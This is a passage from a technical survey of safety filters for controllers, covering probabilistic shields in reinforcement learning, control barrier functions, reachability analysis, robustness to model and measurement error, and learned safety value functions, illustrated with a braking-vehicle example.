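A classical shield blocks every action after which failure might become unavoidable, however unlikely that failure is. On a slippery floor, this can leave the controller with almost no allowed actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. Software called a probabilistic model checker then computes how likely a failure is.

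Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) · R(s')

where P is the probability of moving to state s' and R(s') is the lowest probability of failure that any later behaviour can achieve from there. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

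The threshold applies to each action separately and doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% chance of causing a failure, and the controller could avoid all risk afterwards. A threshold of 1% then allows the shortcut. If the same choice comes up at each of 100 steps and the controller always takes the shortcut, it fails with a probability of 63%. Each risk calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour from the next step on, but the shield doesn't enforce this.

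A threshold of zero is an exception. If the starting state has zero risk, every allowed action keeps the risk at zero, and the result is a classical shield.

Many shields also compute risk only over a limited number of steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other was more rewarding but could lead to a failure later. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no runs were unsafe.

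### Limiting the risk of the whole run

Limiting the probability of failure over a whole run creates a problem that classical shields don't have. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe controllers. Suppose a fair coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door that leads to certain failure, and the limit is 0.5. A controller that takes the bad door in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is within the limit, but one that takes it in both rooms always fails. When the controller chooses the bad door in the left room, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the right one.

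Heck and colleagues respond with shields that can't allow any more controllers without exceeding the risk limit. They start from a classical shield and check recorded actions one at a time, allowing each only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In the coin example, the shield would allow the bad door in whichever room appeared first in the records and block it in the other.

In a simulated power-management task, the unshielded controller failed with a probability of 0.479. A shield that limited only how much risk each action added let every action through, so the probability stayed the same. With a risk limit of 0.05 on the whole run, the new shield kept the failure probability at 0.050 and allowed 84.8% of the controller's actions, compared with 77.1% for the classical shield. The new shield needs memory to store the histories it has approved, up to a few hundred megabytes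 in the benchmarks.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) track a violation budget throughout a run. The budget starts at the permitted failure probability. With each action, the controller assigns a new budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current budget. A failure state always needs a budget of 1, and every other state needs a budget at least equal to its lowest achievable failure probability.

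For example, using numbers from one of Heck and colleagues' models, suppose a task has three stages and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two, the controller can take a shortcut that adds another 10% risk. Either shortcut alone gives a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a per-action threshold of 0.2 allows both, and taking both gives 0.271. A budget of 0.2 also allows the first shortcut, but then leaves at most (0.2 - 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the remaining two stages. The second shortcut would bring their risk to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the controller skips the first shortcut, it can take the second.

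Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the lowest risks are exact, their shield is safe and permits every safe policy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their controller reveals more than that result assumes. In the coin example, it has to assign its budget to one of the two rooms before the toss.

### The toolkit study

To use a shield, reinforcement learning researchers have usually had to write a formal model by hand and connect separate verification software to their training code. Pranger and Könighofer built TempestPy, a Python toolkit that connects the two, and a set of grid worlds whose formal models are generated automatically. They trained controllers in two of these worlds, with and without a preemptive shield, and averaged each result over five runs.

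In the first world, the controller had to reach a goal near lava on tiles where it slipped north or south with probability 0.1. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded controllers earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded controller eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

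In the second world, the controller had to avoid an opponent and received a penalty of 0.01 for each step. The threshold was zero. The shield was designed for an opponent that always made the worst possible move, although the real one followed a fixed patrol. The shielded controller quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded controller's reward stayed low, and the number of captures rose steadily.

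Pranger and Könighofer report these results as training curves, without a table of final values. The study demonstrates the method under favourable conditions, since the formal model matched the world exactly and both worlds were small. The toolkit stores every state individually, so it cannot handle large models.

### When the state or the probabilities are unknown

Shields also exist for partly observed environments, where the controller's observations don't determine the state. An action is then certain to be safe only if it is safe in every state the controller might be in. If the small tank's gauge gave the same reading for levels 2 and 3, the shield could never allow the valve to switch at that reading, because opening it is unsafe at level 3 and closing it is unsafe at level 2.

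If the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can estimate them from samples, but an estimate may be too low. Suppose an action led to failure in 10 of 100 trials. The estimated failure probability is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. A shield that blocks actions with a failure probability above 15% would allow this action if it used the estimate, but block it if it used the upper end of the interval. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield from such intervals, so its guarantee for the whole run holds with a stated confidence, 95% in their experiments.

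The experiments sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator. Shields based on plain estimates often missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples. The interval-based shields met it whenever they could be built, but in some cases small samples left the intervals too wide to build one. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, which is a weak check on small failure probabilities. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the proof.

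Brorholt and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities while the controller trains, knowing at first only which transitions are possible. A cautious shield blocks actions the controller hasn't tried, so the controller never collects the data that could show those actions are safe. The researchers therefore let the controller ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, which makes training somewhat less safe. In a task near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in about 4% of runs, compared with 99.2% without a shield. Its average reward was 8.3, but it was 19.9 at a similar level of safety when the shield used the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, however, the cautious shield kept the controller on the first tolerable route it found, even if a safer one existed.

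### What shields share with control-theory filters

The deletion procedure for the safety game is the backward recursion from reachability analysis, with a margin of 0 in permitted states and -1 in failure states. A permitted state keeps the value 0 if failure can be avoided from it and drops to -1 otherwise. The winning region is a controlled invariant set, and any strategy that stays inside it can serve as the fallback policy. The inductive proof for safety filters therefore also covers classical shields.

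In practice, reachability analysis and shields differ mainly in how they handle continuous motion. A reachability grid interpolates between its points, which is accurate but leaves a numerical error the designer must allow for. A cell model that includes every possible transition avoids this error but can be very conservative, as the braking example showed. A shield also chooses from a finite list of actions, so it can make small corrections only if the designer includes many intermediate actions.

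Shields handle rules about sequences more directly than control-theory filters do, because the automaton tracks the relevant history. A control-theory filter can also enforce the tank's timing rule, but only if the designer adds the time since the last switch to the state.

Probabilistic shields also differ from robust filters in what they assume about disturbances such as wind. A robust filter needs a bound on the wind, but not how often each gust occurs. A probabilistic shield can deal with rare gusts of any strength, but it needs their probabilities, and the risk it computes will be wrong if those probabilities are wrong.

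Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, combine elements of both approaches. They look for a set of continuous states from which some policy can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 - ε. They estimate this probability from data on a grid and subtract a bound on the error between grid points. The statistical guarantee applies to a set chosen before the data are examined, but in practice their shield uses the same data to search for the set and update it. They state that this procedure needs a separate argument before its result counts as certified.

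## What each guarantee assumes, and how to allow for error

Suppose the vehicle is 11 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. Full braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in 10 metres, so a filter that assumes this braking certifies the state as safe. The calculation is correct for that deceleration, but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

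### How each assumption can fail

The table shows how other errors affect the same vehicle. The middle column gives the smallest measured gap at which the vehicle is guaranteed to stop in time when its measured speed is 10 m/s. The last column gives the impact speed if the filter commands full braking only when the measured gap falls to 11 metres.

| Error | Gap needed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
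| None | 10 m | no collision |
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 3.5 m/s |
| Commands take effect 0.2 s late | 12 m | 3.2 m/s |
| Gap 0.5 m shorter and speed 0.5 m/s higher than measured | 11.5 m | 2.3 m/s |
| All three | 16.4 m | 6.6 m/s |

The vehicle coasts for 2 metres during the 0.2-second delay before the brakes act. Together, the three errors add slightly more to the stopping distance than the sum of their separate effects, because a vehicle going faster than estimated also travels farther during the delay and while braking on a wet road.

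A filter that ignores actuator limits can also command more braking than the brakes can deliver and become infeasible. The obstacle might move, too, if it is a person rather than a wall.

### Treating the error as an opponent

In reachability analysis, the designer adds a disturbance d to the vehicle's acceleration and lets it take the worst value up to a bound D. With D below 5 m/s², full braking then slows the vehicle by at least 5 - D, and the safety value function for a vehicle moving towards the wall becomes

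V = s - v²/(2(5 - D))

With D = 1, the value is s - v²/8. The state at 11 metres has a value of -1.5, so the filter would have intervened earlier. On a dry road, the same filter starts braking 2.5 metres before it has to. With D = 2, the required gap at 10 m/s grows to 16.7 metres, and with D = 5 no speed towards the wall is safe.

The error bound can therefore be too small to protect the vehicle or so large that the vehicle is useless. Wabersich and colleagues explain that a set that is controlled invariant for a large range of errors is also controlled invariant for any smaller range inside it. An engineer can so start with a generous bound and tighten it after collecting data, and the old safe set will remain valid.

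Grids limit this method to a few state variables. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grid by building a robust barrier function while the machine runs. The method simulates a fixed policy under sampled disturbances and uses the smallest margin that occurs. If the disturbance bound changes, users can change a number in the simulation without retraining anything. However, the samples may miss the worst disturbance, and the simulation horizon must be long enough to include the moment of greatest danger.

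Knoedler and colleagues also found that the computed slope of the barrier function can be badly wrong if the program looks for the smallest margin only at separate time steps, because the moment of closest approach jumps from one step to the next. They fit a smooth curve through the simulated margins, which removes most of the error.

### Adding a margin to a barrier function

A robust control barrier function requires the barrier condition to hold under the worst disturbance. If the disturbance adds up to D to a single command, the condition becomes

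∇h·a + (∇h·B)u - |∇h·B|D ≥ -αh

For the vehicle with h = s - v²/10 and D = 1, the tightened condition requires 6 m/s² of braking at the edge of the safe set, which is more than the brakes can supply. With h = s - v²/8, which gives a smaller safe set, it requires exactly 5 m/s². The designer must therefore shrink the safe set as well as tighten the condition.

Input-to-state safety answers a different question, namely how far outside the safe set a disturbance can push the machine. Suppose errors can lower dh/dt by at most e, so that the filter achieves only

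dh/dt ≥ -αh - e

When h reaches -e/α, the right-hand side is zero and h can fall no further. The violation is therefore at most e/α, a bound that shrinks as the model improves. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* that this property, unlike robust safety, doesn't require knowing a bound on the disturbance in advance.

To reduce the violation, the designer can add |∇h·B|²/ε to the right-hand side of the ordinary barrier condition, where ε is a positive constant. For a disturbance of up to D, h then stays above -εD²/(4α). For example, if h = s - v²/8, α = 1, D = 1 and ε = 2.5, the filter brakes 1 m/s² harder at 10 m/s than it would without the extra term, and h never falls below -0.625 metres. The designer can then allow for the disturbance by placing an imaginary wall 0.625 metres in front of the real one. A smaller ε would reduce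 this distance, but at 10 m/s the filter would require braking harder than 5 m/s² at the edge of the set.

A constant ε adds the most caution wherever the command has the most effect on h, whether or not the machine is close to danger. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Alan, Taylor and colleagues let the margin vary with the state, which makes the filter less conservative. The same group later tested the approach on a full-size truck without a trailer (*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, 2022). The truck's brakes behaved less simply than the model assumed, and the original filter failed to keep a safe distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard. After the researchers measured the discrepancy and added a margin to match it, the truck braked early enough.

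Wet brakes differ from wind because their error is proportional to the command. A command of -2 m/s² falls short by 0.4 m/s², and a command of -5 m/s² falls short by 1 m/s². Lyu and colleagues note that an ordinary input-to-state-safe controller covers added disturbances but not errors of this kind. Their modified controller tolerates any actuator that delivers at least half of each command, but it has to issue larger commands. It can't do so once the vehicle is braking fully, and then only a larger gap can make up for the wet road. With limited brakes, a designer can also treat the shortfall as an added disturbance of up to 1 m/s², which is safe but too cautious during gentle braking.

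*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) instead estimates each actuator's effectiveness during operation, starting from known upper and lower limits.

Even without a margin, a barrier filter reduces the effect of the error. On the wet road, if a filter let the vehicle coast until it was 10 metres from the wall, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. With h = s - v²/10 and α = 1, the barrier filter starts braking at 20 metres, and the vehicle hits the wall at less than 2 m/s.

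### Wrong readings

A filter has only an estimate of the state. If the designer knows a bound on the estimation error, that bound defines a region around the estimate that contains the true state. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides existing methods for handling this error into two groups. Point-based methods check the barrier condition at the estimate and subtract a safety term. Set-based methods search for one command that satisfies the condition at every state in the region.

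Rober and colleagues found that point-based filters allowed collisions when errors grew, while set-based filters struggled to choose a way around an obstacle. If the robot might be slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre line, the best swerve differs between the two cases, and slowing down may be a command that suits both. In *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) found their own set-based filter less conservative than existing alternatives in simulation. The same filter was safe but slow in the obstacle tests by Rober and colleagues.

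Their compromise takes the worst case only for the part of the condition that doesn't involve the command:

min over x in the region of [∇h(x)·a(x) + αh(x)] + ∇h(x̂)·B(x̂)u ≥ 0

where x̂ is the estimate. Take the vehicle at a reading of 13 metres and 10 m/s, with h = s - v²/10, α = 1 and possible errors of 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s. The required braking rises from 3.5 to about 4.5 m/s². Because the formula evaluates the command's effect only at the estimate, it doesn't guarantee safety by itself. A further check on the chosen command can confirm that the condition holds throughout the region.

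Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the minimisation, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the guarantee. They compared the filters in 1,000 runs of a simulated drone with 12 state variables. At a medium error level, the plain barrier filter failed in 17.7% of runs, and three point-based filters failed in 3.8% to 15.7%. The set-based filter never failed, but it ran out of time in 2% of runs and took 45 milliseconds per step. The two new filters never failed or ran out of time, and took 2.3 and 0.6 milliseconds per step.

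They then tested the neural version on a four-legged robot whose own position estimate lagged by up to 18% of the distance travelled, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The plain filter kept the robot clear of two obstacles in 7 of 10 trials, and the neural filter did so in all 10. The researchers had set the error bound to cover both the drift and the added error, so the trials show what a filter can do with a correct bound but not how to find one.

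*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses only the estimated state. It keeps the estimate in a smaller set, chosen so that the true state must then lie in the original safe set.

### Commands that last and commands that arrive late

A digital controller holds each command until the next update, so a barrier condition that holds at the update may fail a moment later. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, correct for this with a bound on how sharply h can curve downwards. If T is the time between updates and the second derivative of h never falls below -η, one of their conditions is

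dh/dt ≥ -(γ/T)h + Tη/2

with γ between 0 and 1. The last term covers the most that the curvature can take away before the next update.

With γ = 1 and T = 0.1 seconds, the first term allows the same decrease as α = 10. That setting let the vehicle accelerate at 5 m/s² from 12 metres and 10 m/s, which left it with 5 centimetres less than it needed to stop. For this vehicle, η is 10 m/s², so the correction is 0.5 m/s and the acceleration limit falls to 4.75 m/s². After one step, h is then 4 millimetres above zero. Full braking would still stop the vehicle in time from there, but it no longer satisfies the corrected condition, so the filter needs an explicit rule to brake fully in such states.

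Breeden and colleagues prove that their correction is less than half as large as an earlier one. In simulations, a wheeled robot and a turning spacecraft finished tasks under the new conditions that were impossible under the old one. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) checks the predicted value of h at the next update instead of h's rate of change, and adds a buffer for the time between updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts a small violation, and shows that the system stays in a slightly enlarged set if the holding errors are small enough.

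A delay needs a different remedy because, as *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explains, the filter can't change commands that it has already sent. It has to predict the state x_p that the machine will reach when the new command takes effect, and apply the barrier condition there. If the delay is 0.2 seconds and the pending commands are all zero, the vehicle at 11 metres has an x_p of 9 metres at 10 m/s, which is already unsafe. At 10 m/s, the filter must therefore start braking at 12 metres, or at 14.2 metres if the pending commands are full acceleration. If the prediction has errors, the filter can only guarantee that the machine stays within a larger set.

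*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) handles sampled control and input delay together. It computes the safe set from a backup controller that holds each command constant between updates, as the real machine does.

### Tubes around a predicted plan

A predictive filter's backup plan assumes that the machine follows its model exactly. If an unexpected push of up to 1 m/s² acts on the vehicle for two seconds, the vehicle can end up 2 metres beyond its planned position and 2 m/s too fast. A tube-based filter surrounds the plan with a set of possible deviations, the tube, and uses a simple feedback controller to steer the machine back towards the plan. Hsu and colleagues write the filter as

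minimise |u₀ - u_des|²
subject to planned states outside an enlarged failure set,
planned commands within reduced limits,
and x_N in a reduced terminal set

The enlargements and reductions leave room for the tube. The vehicle's feedback controller needs 1 m/s² of braking in reserve to cancel the push, so the plan may use only 4 m/s². The vehicle again needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, plus room for any deviation that builds up before the feedback acts.

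Wabersich and colleagues instead make the constraints stricter with each step of the plan, as in the method for returning after a violation. At step i, each limit is (1 - ε_i) times its original value, where ε₀ = 0 and ε_i grows with i. Here, when the plan moves forward one step, the limits on its remaining steps loosen. This extra room absorbs the latest disturbance, so the filter can adjust the old plan and keep it valid.

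A filter with a fixed fallback policy can instead simulate all possible outcomes at once. If the vehicle is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, braking at between 4 and 5 m/s² would stop it anywhere from 2 metres short of the wall to half a metre past it. Since this range includes a collision, the filter would reject any command that leads to this state. Hsu and colleagues note that a fallback designed without considering the uncertainty can make the filter conservative.

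### Learning the bound from data

Engineers often don't know how wrong their model is. Gaussian process regression estimates the error from measurements, and returns both a best guess μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and command. The filter then assumes that the true error lies in the interval

μ - βσ ≤ error ≤ μ + βσ

where β sets the confidence level, about 1.96 for 95% in one dimension. Suppose braking tests give an estimate of 4.6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. The filter would assume at least 4.2 m/s² and require 11.9 metres at 10 m/s. Where there are few measurements, σ is large and the filter is more careful.

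As Wabersich and colleagues point out, this common choice of β gives 95% confidence at any single state, but a filter needs the interval to hold at every state the machine might visit. Intervals that cover the whole function require further assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the error can change, and can be too wide to use. The data can also be noisy, because accelerations usually have to be calculated from differences between noisy speed readings. Taking differences amplifies the noise, and smoothing the readings removes real, rapid changes as well.

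A learned bound also covers only the conditions in which the engineer collected the data. Wabersich and colleagues describe a drone that had learned to fly close to the ground before the researchers switched on a fan. The old model didn't account for the new wind, so relying on that model could lead to a crash. A version that compared its predictions with new measurements detected the mismatch and kept the drone away from the fan. In a related simulation with ten state variables, recomputing the safe set took more than three minutes on average, and the same check kept the drone out of the windy area until the new set was ready.

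A predictive filter can use σ directly by accepting only backup plans that stay in regions where the model is accurate enough. In a simulation, an optimiser tuned a drone's landing controller over 240 attempts. The drone repeatedly hit the ground without a filter, but never did with a filter designed for a 90% probability of safety.

Conformal prediction avoids a model of the error altogether. The engineer records how far n past predictions were from the truth, sorts these errors and takes as the bound

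q = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 - δ), rounded up

The next error then exceeds q with probability at most δ. With 99 braking tests and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. The bound holds for any error distribution if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Tests on a dry road meet this condition for another dry stop but not for a wet one. A filter can also break the condition by steering the machine into situations that were rare in the tests. To cover a whole run instead of one prediction, the engineer has to compute q from the largest error in each past run.

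### Uncertain transitions in a shield

In a probabilistic shield, the model error lies in the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who replace each estimate with a confidence interval, calculate the risk as if an opponent chose the worst probabilities that the data allow. The lowest risk R of a state that isn't itself a failure then satisfies

R(s) = min over actions a of max over allowed P of the sum over s' of P(s')R(s')

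For example, suppose an action leads either to a state with a 10% risk or to one with a 50% risk. If the riskier state has an estimated probability of 20%, the action's risk is 18%. If the data are consistent with any probability from 10% to 30%, the shield uses 30% and calculates a risk of 22%.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same kind of shield from a fixed set of recorded data. Its model, like that of Brorholt and colleagues, has a probability interval for each transition assumed to be possible and exactly zero for every other. The intervals therefore allow for errors in the probabilities but not for events that the designer left out, a limitation shared by the abstraction behind a classical shield.

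### Robust and probabilistic guarantees

While a robust guarantee covers every disturbance within the bound, a probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of failure:

P(x_k is outside the failure set for all k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 - δ

Some papers instead limit the probability of a violation at each step. This guarantee is much weaker, because small risks add up over a run, as they do with a shield's per-action threshold.

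A designer can combine the two kinds of guarantee. If an error bound learned from data is correct with a probability of 95%, a robust filter that uses it is safe with a probability of at least 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance that the bound is wrong, not a new risk on each trip. If the bound is wrong, the same failure may recur whenever the conditions are the same.

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. For cars, they warn that dangerous events are often so rare that a statistical assessment misses them, so a system that always fails in one unusual situation can still count as safe. A robust guarantee covers rare events within its bound, but it doesn't show that the bound is right.

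Both kinds are therefore conditional. Self-driving car developers state the conditions as an operational design domain, the circumstances in which a system is designed to work, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. Hsu and colleagues use this idea to answer the objection that safety guarantees are impossible to meet. A guarantee only rules out a particular failure under particular conditions.

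An accurate guarantee for the braking vehicle would be that it won't hit a stationary wall on a straight, level road if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², commands take effect within 0.2 seconds, and the distance and speed readings are within 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s of the true values. Under these conditions, and if the commands already on their way don't accelerate the vehicle, the filter has to start braking when the measured distance to the wall is 16.4 metres. The vehicle also needs to detect when these conditions no longer hold, for example by comparing commanded and measured deceleration.

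*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) sets a good example by listing what its proof leaves out. The filter handles disturbances and bounded model errors of a known form. The proof doesn't cover errors in how strongly commands act on the machine (the wet road in the braking example), measurement noise (the wrong readings) or the time between updates (the held command), unless the designer can express their effects in that form.

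### When the disturbance is a person

Suppose the wall is a pedestrian who may walk towards the vehicle at up to w metres per second. Full braking from speed v takes v/5 seconds, so the vehicle needs a gap of

s ≥ v²/10 + wv/5

At 10 m/s and w = 1.5, this is 13 metres. The pedestrian could still walk into the vehicle after it has stopped. If that counts as a failure, a vehicle standing still in front of a person is never safe, so the designer may decide to count only collisions that happen while the vehicle is moving.

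In a crowd, anyone nearby might step into the robot's path, so standing still may be the only command that passes the check. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues mention early self-driving prototypes that gave up on merging onto a moderately busy highway and took the exit.

Adaptive filters narrow the assumed range of human behaviour based on what the robot observes. If the pedestrian is walking away, the filter might set w to zero and let the vehicle come within 10 metres. If the pedestrian then turns around, the vehicle may be unable to stop in time. Hsu and colleagues note that such filters usually cannot guarantee safety for all time unless the designer adds further assumptions about people. Some designers base these on traffic rules, for example by assuming that other drivers obey them. Others track how well the robot's predictions match what people do,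 and allow for a wider range of movements when the predictions fail.

Most of these methods also assume that the robot will learn nothing more about a person's intentions while it carries out its plan. This makes them more cautious than necessary, since a robot that slows down slightly may see a second later which way the person is going. Hsu and colleagues consider it an open problem to build filters that account for such future observations.

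### Comparing the four families

The table compares the basic versions of the four filters, which many practical designs combine.

| | Reachability | Barrier function | Predictive filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | Dynamics with few state variables | Dynamics linear in the command, and a valid h | Dynamics that a computer can simulate quickly, and a terminal set | Finite model with every transition that matters to the rule |
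| Uncertainty covered | Any disturbance within a bound | Bounded disturbances, or a bounded violation | Bounded or learned model error, through tubes | Worst-case moves, or intervals of probabilities |
| Computation before use | Very heavy, exponential in the number of state variables | Finding h, which can be hard | Terminal set and size of the tube | Search through all states of the model |
| Computation during use | Looking up V | Small quadratic program | Simulation or optimisation at every step | Looking up the allowed actions |
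| Outside the assumptions | Little room for error, because the filter acts only at the edge | Violation grows with the error, if the actuators have power in reserve | Possibly no valid plan; the last plan or relaxed constraints take over | No guarantee after an unlisted transition; wrong probabilities give wrong risks |
| When to choose it | Up to about six state variables, when the largest safe set matters | Fast control loops, when a good h is known and smooth commands matter | Many state variables, a good model and a fast onboard computer | Separate choices and rules about order or timing |

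## Learning the filter when no usable model exists

A detailed simulation of a four-legged robot can have 36 state variables, six times as many as a reachability grid can handle. The robot's feet make and break contact with the ground, so its equations of motion rarely have the simple form that barrier filters need. But engineers usually have a simulator, which returns the next state for any state and command. A neural network can learn the safety value function from it, but the result lacks the guarantees of the earlier methods.

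### Why the recursion needs a discount

Reachability analysis updates the value at every grid point in turn. Reinforcement learning instead updates a network from single transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state. It moves the network's output for the state towards a target calculated from the network's output for the next state. This reliably leads to the correct value function only if the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two value functions closer together by at least a fixed factor.

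The safety recursion is not a contraction, so it can get stuck on a wrong answer, as it did when every grid point started at -100. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with the remedy, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which they introduced in 2019. Without disturbances, the discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(x) = (1 - γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

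Taking a minimum or maximum never increases the largest difference between two candidate functions, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so repeated updates converge to the only solution. With γ = 0.9, one update at a gap of 8 metres raises a value of -100 to 0.1 × 8 - 0.9 × 100 = -89.2. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves that the updates converge. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the run continues after each step.

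The discount also changes the solution, because it mixes the present margin into the equation. The result can be higher than the true value but never lower, so it may count states as safe when failure is already unavoidable. The table shows the effect on the braking vehicle, with steps of 0.1 seconds.

| γ | Value at 8 m and 10 m/s | Smallest gap counted as safe at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 m | 5.2 m |
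| 0.99 | -1.3 m | 9.3 m |
| 0.999 | -1.9 m | 9.9 m |
| No discount | -2 m | 10 m |

With γ = 0.9, a filter could let the vehicle get within 5.2 metres of the wall at 10 m/s, and the vehicle would then crash at about 7 m/s even under full braking. A γ close to 1 nearly removes this error but slows learning. Halving the distance to the solution takes about 7 full updates with γ = 0.9, 69 with 0.99 and nearly 700 with 0.999. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative equation that converges faster.

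The filter can't use V alone to evaluate a command unless it can predict the next state. Many researchers therefore train a critic Q(x, u), which estimates the value of applying u now and the best commands afterwards. The filter can then check a command by evaluating Q, without a model. Another network, the actor, learns to output the command with the highest Q and serves as the fallback policy. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses a related method with its own reward formula and includes tests on a physical soft robot.

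### Training on the differential equation

If the designer knows the equations of motion but the system has too many state variables for a grid, a network can learn V directly from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, using a method called DeepReach. The training program calculates the exact slopes of the network's output, then inserts the output and slopes into the equation at random states and times. It adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation, which would be zero everywhere for the true solution. Training needs no simulated runs, and the effort depends on how complicated the solution is rather than directly on the number of state variables.

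*Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to learn barrier functions. It adds the barrier condition's decay constant α to the equation and to the network's inputs, so an operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining. The network is built from smooth sine functions, so it has a gradient everywhere, even where the true value function has a kink.

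For a car with three state variables, the learned safe set closely matched the one computed on a grid, but the network wrongly classified about 2% of the points as safe. Kim and colleagues then trained a network for three cars together, with nine state variables, and compared it with an earlier kind of neural barrier function. In simulation, 0.8% to 2.2% of runs started from a state that the new network classified as safe and ended in a collision, compared with 28% to 31% for the earlier kind.

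In another test, three small robots drove at constant speed towards changing goals for five minutes per setting. With α = 0.5, they collided twice with the new filter, 21 times with the earlier neural barrier and 37 times without a filter. With a grid-based filter that considered only the nearest robot, they collided once but reached about 30% fewer goals. With α = 1, they collided nine times with the new filter. Some of the collisions happened outside the area covered in training.

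### Training against an opponent

A robust value function assumes the worst disturbance at every step, but searching for that disturbance is too slow for a complex robot. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) replaces the search with a disturbance policy, a network trained to cause failures. The critic now estimates Q(x, u, d). Over many simulated games, the controller learns to raise this value while the disturbance policy learns to lower it.

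The result depends on how well the disturbance policy learns to oppose the controller. Suppose a disturbance can weaken the vehicle's brakes by up to 1 m/s², but the policy has learned to weaken them by only 0.5 m/s². In training, the vehicle then always stops from 10 m/s within 11.1 metres, so the critic learns that this distance is enough. In the real worst case the vehicle needs 12.5 metres, so if it started braking 11.1 metres from the wall, it would hit the wall at about 3.3 m/s.

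ISAACS therefore updates the disturbance policy and the critic more often than the controller. It also keeps a leaderboard of past opponents. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains that this prevents a policy from overfitting to a single adversary.

Training can still cycle, with each policy reacting to the other's latest change. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by letting the disturbance policy learn faster than the controller and by making each critic update account for how both policies will respond to it. The paper proves that training converges to an equilibrium in which neither policy can gain from a small change, provided that training starts close enough to such an equilibrium. A different pair of policies might still be better.

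One test of the method used a four-legged robot that had to stay upright while a person pulled on it. Training had included forces of up to 50 newtons. With the new method, the robot withstood a peak of more than 120 newtons and stayed up for the full 25 seconds, while with an ISAACS policy it fell under a smaller peak force. This was a single demonstration, and the pulls differed between the two policies, so it is weak evidence about how much better the new method is.

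### Using a learned value as a barrier

A learned critic can also support gradual corrections. Instead of waiting for the value to reach zero, the filter picks the command nearest to the desired one that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

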